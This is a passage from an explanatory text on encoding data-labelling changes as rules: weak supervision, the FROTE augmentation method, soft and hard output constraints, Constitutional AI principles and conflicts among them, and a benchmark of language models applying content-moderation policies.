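| MeTaL | 53.8% | 69.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| FlyingSquid | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.5% | 69.0% |

A simple majority vote was the best of these before the repairs and hardly improved after them, so much of the other methods' gain came from correcting their wrong assessments of the rules. The test also somewhat favoured the repairs, because the team chose the known items so that Snorkel had mislabelled exactly half of them. A project can only do that if it already has a larger set of labelled items to choose from.

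Repaired rules are longer, which makes them harder to audit. The original star rule has three parts: one condition and two outcomes. After repair with 40 known items, the 21 rules for sorting news had an average of 28 parts each. A reviewer would have to read almost 600 parts, many of them single words that happened to separate a few examples.

### Changing the data until the model follows the rule

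Even a perfect rule for the training labels may not produce a model that obeys it. A bank that lowers its minimum age for a loan from 30 to 26 may have few past applicants in their late twenties, so relabelling them gives the model little to learn from. Alkan and colleagues designed FROTE for such cases. It works on tables of data, where each item is a row of numbers and categories:

1. The user writes a rule, such as "if the applicant is over 26 and earns more than 50,000, approve".
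2. FROTE relabels or removes existing rows that meet the condition but have a different label. The user can also tell it to leave them alone.
3. It picks rows that meet the condition and finds similar rows that meet it too. From a 27-year-old and a 29-year-old applicant, it might invent a 28-year-old with an income between theirs. The rule supplies the label.
4. It retrains the model with the invented rows and keeps them only if a combined score improves. Half of the score is the model's agreement with the rule, and half is its performance on rows outside the rule.
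5. It repeats this until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds or invented rows.

If too few rows meet the condition, FROTE temporarily drops part of the condition to find similar rows, then adjusts the rows it invents so that they meet the full rule.

Alkan and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three kinds of model. They extracted rules that described a trained model's behaviour, rather than having users write them, then altered the rules at random by reversing a comparison, changing a value and adding a condition. Adding invented rows improved the combined score over relabelling alone in the vast majority of runs, and helped most when the training data contained no rows covered by the rule.

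The table gives average changes in percentage points for two kinds of model. Logistic regression draws a single straight boundary between categories, while a random forest can treat small regions separately.

| Dataset | Logistic regression: agreement with rules | Logistic regression: F1 elsewhere | Random forest: agreement with rules | Random forest: F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | +35.4 | −2.3 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
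| Nursery applications | +13.1 | −0.8 | +7.4 | 0.0 |
| Car ratings | +10.9 | −2.6 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Breast cancer | +3.9 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Logistic regression gained more, but its results elsewhere got slightly worse, as one would expect if moving its boundary to fit the rule also moves it for everything else. The gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points for the wine data, so a bank couldn't rely on these averages to predict the effect of its own rule.

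FROTE also gives auditors invented rows to check. For logistic regression on Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, it added an average of 36% as many rows as the data already contained. The team can log each added row, and Alkan and colleagues recommend keeping the original data, the rules and the new dataset together. The log only records what went into the training, so the team still has to test the resulting model.

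### Correcting the output

Changing particular decisions may not require retraining the model. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer between an existing model and its users. The system shows a user the rule that seems to explain a prediction, the user edits it, and the system stores both versions.

In the example of the bank's new age limit, suppose the old model rejects an applicant aged 28. Under a *soft constraint*, the system changes the age to 31 and runs the model again. If the model now accepts the application, age was the obstacle and the bank approves the loan. If the applicant also has large debts, the model may still reject the application. Under a *hard constraint*, the system approves anyone who meets the new rule, regardless of the model's output.

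The forum could do something similar with text. A hard constraint would let through every comment that mentions a goblin and contains no threat. A soft constraint might replace "goblin" with "player" and run the classifier on "Nice try, player. Back to your cave." If the classifier still flags the comment, something other than the word "goblin" is causing the flag.

In most of the first experiments by Daly and colleagues, soft constraints worked better than hard ones because they still used what the model had learned about everything the rule left out. Hard constraints worked better for predicting the result of noughts and crosses, where fixed rules decide the answer, and when the underlying model had been trained on only 2% of the data and its predictions were too poor to be useful. Again, a program simulated the user. It took its corrections from rules learned on the whole dataset, including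 the items later used for testing, so these results probably overstate how well the method works.

Alkan and colleagues compared both kinds of constraint with FROTE, using three rules at a time. The table shows the average change in overall score, in percentage points, for random forests.

| Dataset | Soft constraint | Hard constraint | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | +0.1 | −21.5 | +4.1 |
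| Mushrooms | +0.1 | −15.3 | +0.9 |
| Adult | +11.4 | −12.1 | +3.6 |

The paper claims that FROTE did better on every dataset, but with this kind of model the soft constraint clearly did better on Adult. The hard constraints mainly worsened results for items outside the new rules, probably because the system gives the opposite label to anything that met the old rule but doesn't meet the new one. If a bank raises its minimum age from 30 to 35, the system refuses a 32-year-old even if there are other grounds for approving the loan.

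Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, describe output corrections as a "band-aid" that works less well the further the desired behaviour is from the model's own. They also say that people can predict the intended effect of editing a condition more easily than the effect of adjusting a model's weights or a single training item. Two of the four authors helped to develop the methods under discussion, but the point seems sound.

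### What a rule leaves open

The person who writes a rule may not know the subject. If someone who had never played the game wrote "if a comment contains *goblin*, label it harmful", one misunderstanding would determine 40 labels and the label of every later comment with that word. Three labellers judging the comments separately might at least have disagreed. The record of a rule therefore needs the same details as the record of a label, including who wrote it, what they knew and which guideline they were following.

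In FROTE, someone who isn't certain of a rule can have it assign a label with a probability of, for example, 80%. Alkan and colleagues tried this with deliberately wrong rules. On the mushroom data, accuracy on the items the rule covered rose by 25 points when the probability was 80% and by 17 points when it was 100%, but results varied widely across only 50 runs, so the difference could be due to chance. Teso and colleagues point out that experts may find it hard to supply such probabilities.

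The words of a rule also need interpreting, unless they refer only to things a program can count. "Contains *goblin*" is exact but misses "gobbo" and a picture of a goblin. "Is friendly teasing" is much closer to what the forum wants, but somebody has to decide which comments are friendly. Splitting the question into simpler features doesn't necessarily help. Balagopalan and colleagues found that asking people about features produced more violations than asking them directly whether the rule was broken.

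Conflicts become more common as a rule set grows, because twenty rules form 190 pairs and any pair may disagree about some items. Alkan and colleagues suggest removing the overlap from both rules, giving it a mixture of the two labels, or asking the people who wrote the rules to agree. Labelling a comment half harmful wouldn't make sense if it is both a goblin joke and a threat, so the rule writers have to decide which rule takes priority. In some of the datasets, the team couldn't assemble 15 or 20 rules without a conflict. But those rules were random variations, and people who work together would presumably contradict each other less often.

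The most important limit is that writing a relabelling as a rule makes the change to the data easier to understand but not, by itself, the change to the model. Suppose the goblin rule, with its exception for threats, changes 37 labels. If the moderator had made the same 37 changes by hand, the training file would be identical, and training with the same random seed would produce the same classifier. In either case, the classifier might learn that goblin jokes are harmless, that anything mentioning a cave is harmless, or that threats are acceptable when they contain the word "goblin".

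A rule makes the model easier to test. The team can write 50 new comments that meet its condition and count how many the classifier labels as the rule requires. If it gets 43 right, its true rate on such comments is probably between 74% and 93%. The team should also test comments just outside the rule, such as threats against goblins.

| Where the change happens | What a reviewer can check in advance | What still needs a test |
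|---|---|---|
| Labels changed by hand | The new labels, and any logged reasons | Whether similar items got the same treatment, and what the model learns |
| A rule applied to training labels | The condition, the items it covers and its conflicts | What the model learns |
| A soft constraint on outputs | Which items the system will ask about again | Whether the model's answer changes |
| A hard constraint on outputs | Exactly which decisions will change | Whether the rule suits cases its author didn't foresee |

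Only a hard constraint gives complete control over the result, because it overrides the model. This is useful when an organisation has promised a particular outcome, but any mistake in the rule directly reaches every affected user.

### Principles and rubrics for language models

Developers of language models also use written rules, though these are usually much less exact than "contains *goblin*". In a method called Constitutional AI, a language model compares replies according to written principles, such as respecting privacy, and its choices replace human preference labels. In Anthropic's early description of the method, the model used one principle at a time instead of weighing them all. The principles were public, but readers couldn't tell from them what would happen when two conflicted.

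*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how often principles conflict. It used pairs of replies from two public sets of preference labels about safety, and had GPT-4o judge which reply in each pair better followed each of 21 principles from an earlier project. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different replies. In the rest, either no principle favoured a reply or all those that did favoured the same one.

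When the principles favoured the same reply, human labellers still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in the other dataset. The paper calls these choices arbitrary, which goes too far. The labellers had not worked from these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely left its labellers to their own intuitions. They may also have read a principle differently from GPT-4o, or cared about something that wasn't on the list. The principles could also count as agreeing when only one favoured a reply and the other 20 were neutral. The figures do show that these principles poorly describe how the labels came about.

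Adding more principles would not remove the need for judgement. Buyl and colleagues explain that it leaves fewer pairs undecided but probably creates more conflicts, while making each principle more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered. They compare labellers with judges, who also have to weigh principles against each other. But courts build up precedents that others can review, whereas a preference label records only which reply the labeller chose.

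The researchers also examined whether models learn the same priorities as the labellers. For each group of labels, they ranked the principles by how often each one won when it conflicted with another. A reward model based on Llama 3 8B and trained on Anthropic's data ranked 14% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order to the human labellers. A language model trained with that reward model reversed 71% of the pairs, compared with 69% before the training. So the reward model had learned the labellers' priorities fairly well, but they didn't carry over to the language model. This is only one small model, and its answers went against agreed principles about two thirds of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers' method of asking for its preferences may not have worked properly.

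A *scoring rubric* is more definite than a list of principles because it breaks a good reply down into criteria and gives each a number of points. If a medical reply earns five points for the correct dose and one for a friendly tone, readers can see that accuracy takes priority, and can object if they disagree. A rubric also makes it easier to find out where people disagree. But somebody still has to judge whether a reply meets a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly", and the HealthBench physicians often disagreed in judgements of this kind.

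### Models that read the policy

A forum could also give its written policy to a language model and ask it to apply the policy to each new comment. The team could then add the goblin exception to the policy without relabelling or retraining. Unlike a hard constraint, the exception only works if the model applies it correctly.

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,166 combinations of images and text. They split the public moderation policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 basic rules and recorded how the rules affect each other. For example, an exception for posts that raise awareness of violence may override a ban on graphic images. In 1,248 of the cases, the right decision depended on missing information, such as whether the audience included children or the image had a medical purpose.

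The table compares the best of ten models on each task with the average score of two trained people on a sample of the cases. The first three rows give F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, and the last row gives the percentage of cases in which every answer was right.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules apply | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules affect each other | 64.8 | 86.7 |
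| Recognise whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Reach the right decision for one case in every context supplied | 35.4 | 84.2 |

LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained specifically for safety, had the highest score of any model at recognising prohibited content (83.7), but scored only 4.7 at identifying how rules affect each other. Such a model might reliably detect a wound in a photograph and still wrongly remove the first-aid lesson that includes it.

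Lu and colleagues also gave the models a list of the relevant rules and their connections, to see whether this would help them recognise missing information. Eight of nine models improved, but by no more than 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 got 3.8 points worse. The systems date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, and the reference answers depend on how the researchers divided up the policies. Even so, a team that moves its rules from a program to a prompt should test the overlaps and exceptions separately, because a high score on obvious violations is weak evidence that a model handles them correctly.

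### Choosing rules, labels or both

A rule is better than relabelling by hand when one fact or policy settles many items and a program can check the condition. The loan age and the meaning of "goblin" are examples. If a condition must always lead to the same decision, as when any comment containing a user's home address must be hidden, the team should apply the rule to the classifier's output instead of relying on the classifier to learn it.

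Hand labels are better than rules when the answer depends on the whole comment or when nobody can state the condition a rule should test. No list of words would separate bluntness from insult in comments like "You're being ridiculous". If labellers disagree about where bluntness becomes insult, a rule written before they resolve this would only apply one person's view to every comment.

Most projects will do best with a mix of rules and hand labelling. A rule can find comments whose labels may need changing, and people who know the subject can label those comments without seeing the rule's label. The comments where their labels differ from the rule's show which exceptions the rule needs. The team should keep some of these hand-labelled comments out of training and use them to test the finished model.

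With 40 goblin comments, the moderator can read them all. With 4,000, the team might read 100 at random. If all 100 are harmless, the share of harmful ones is probably below 3%, which could still be up to 120 comments. If some of those could be threats, the team should search for threats directly before it runs the rule.
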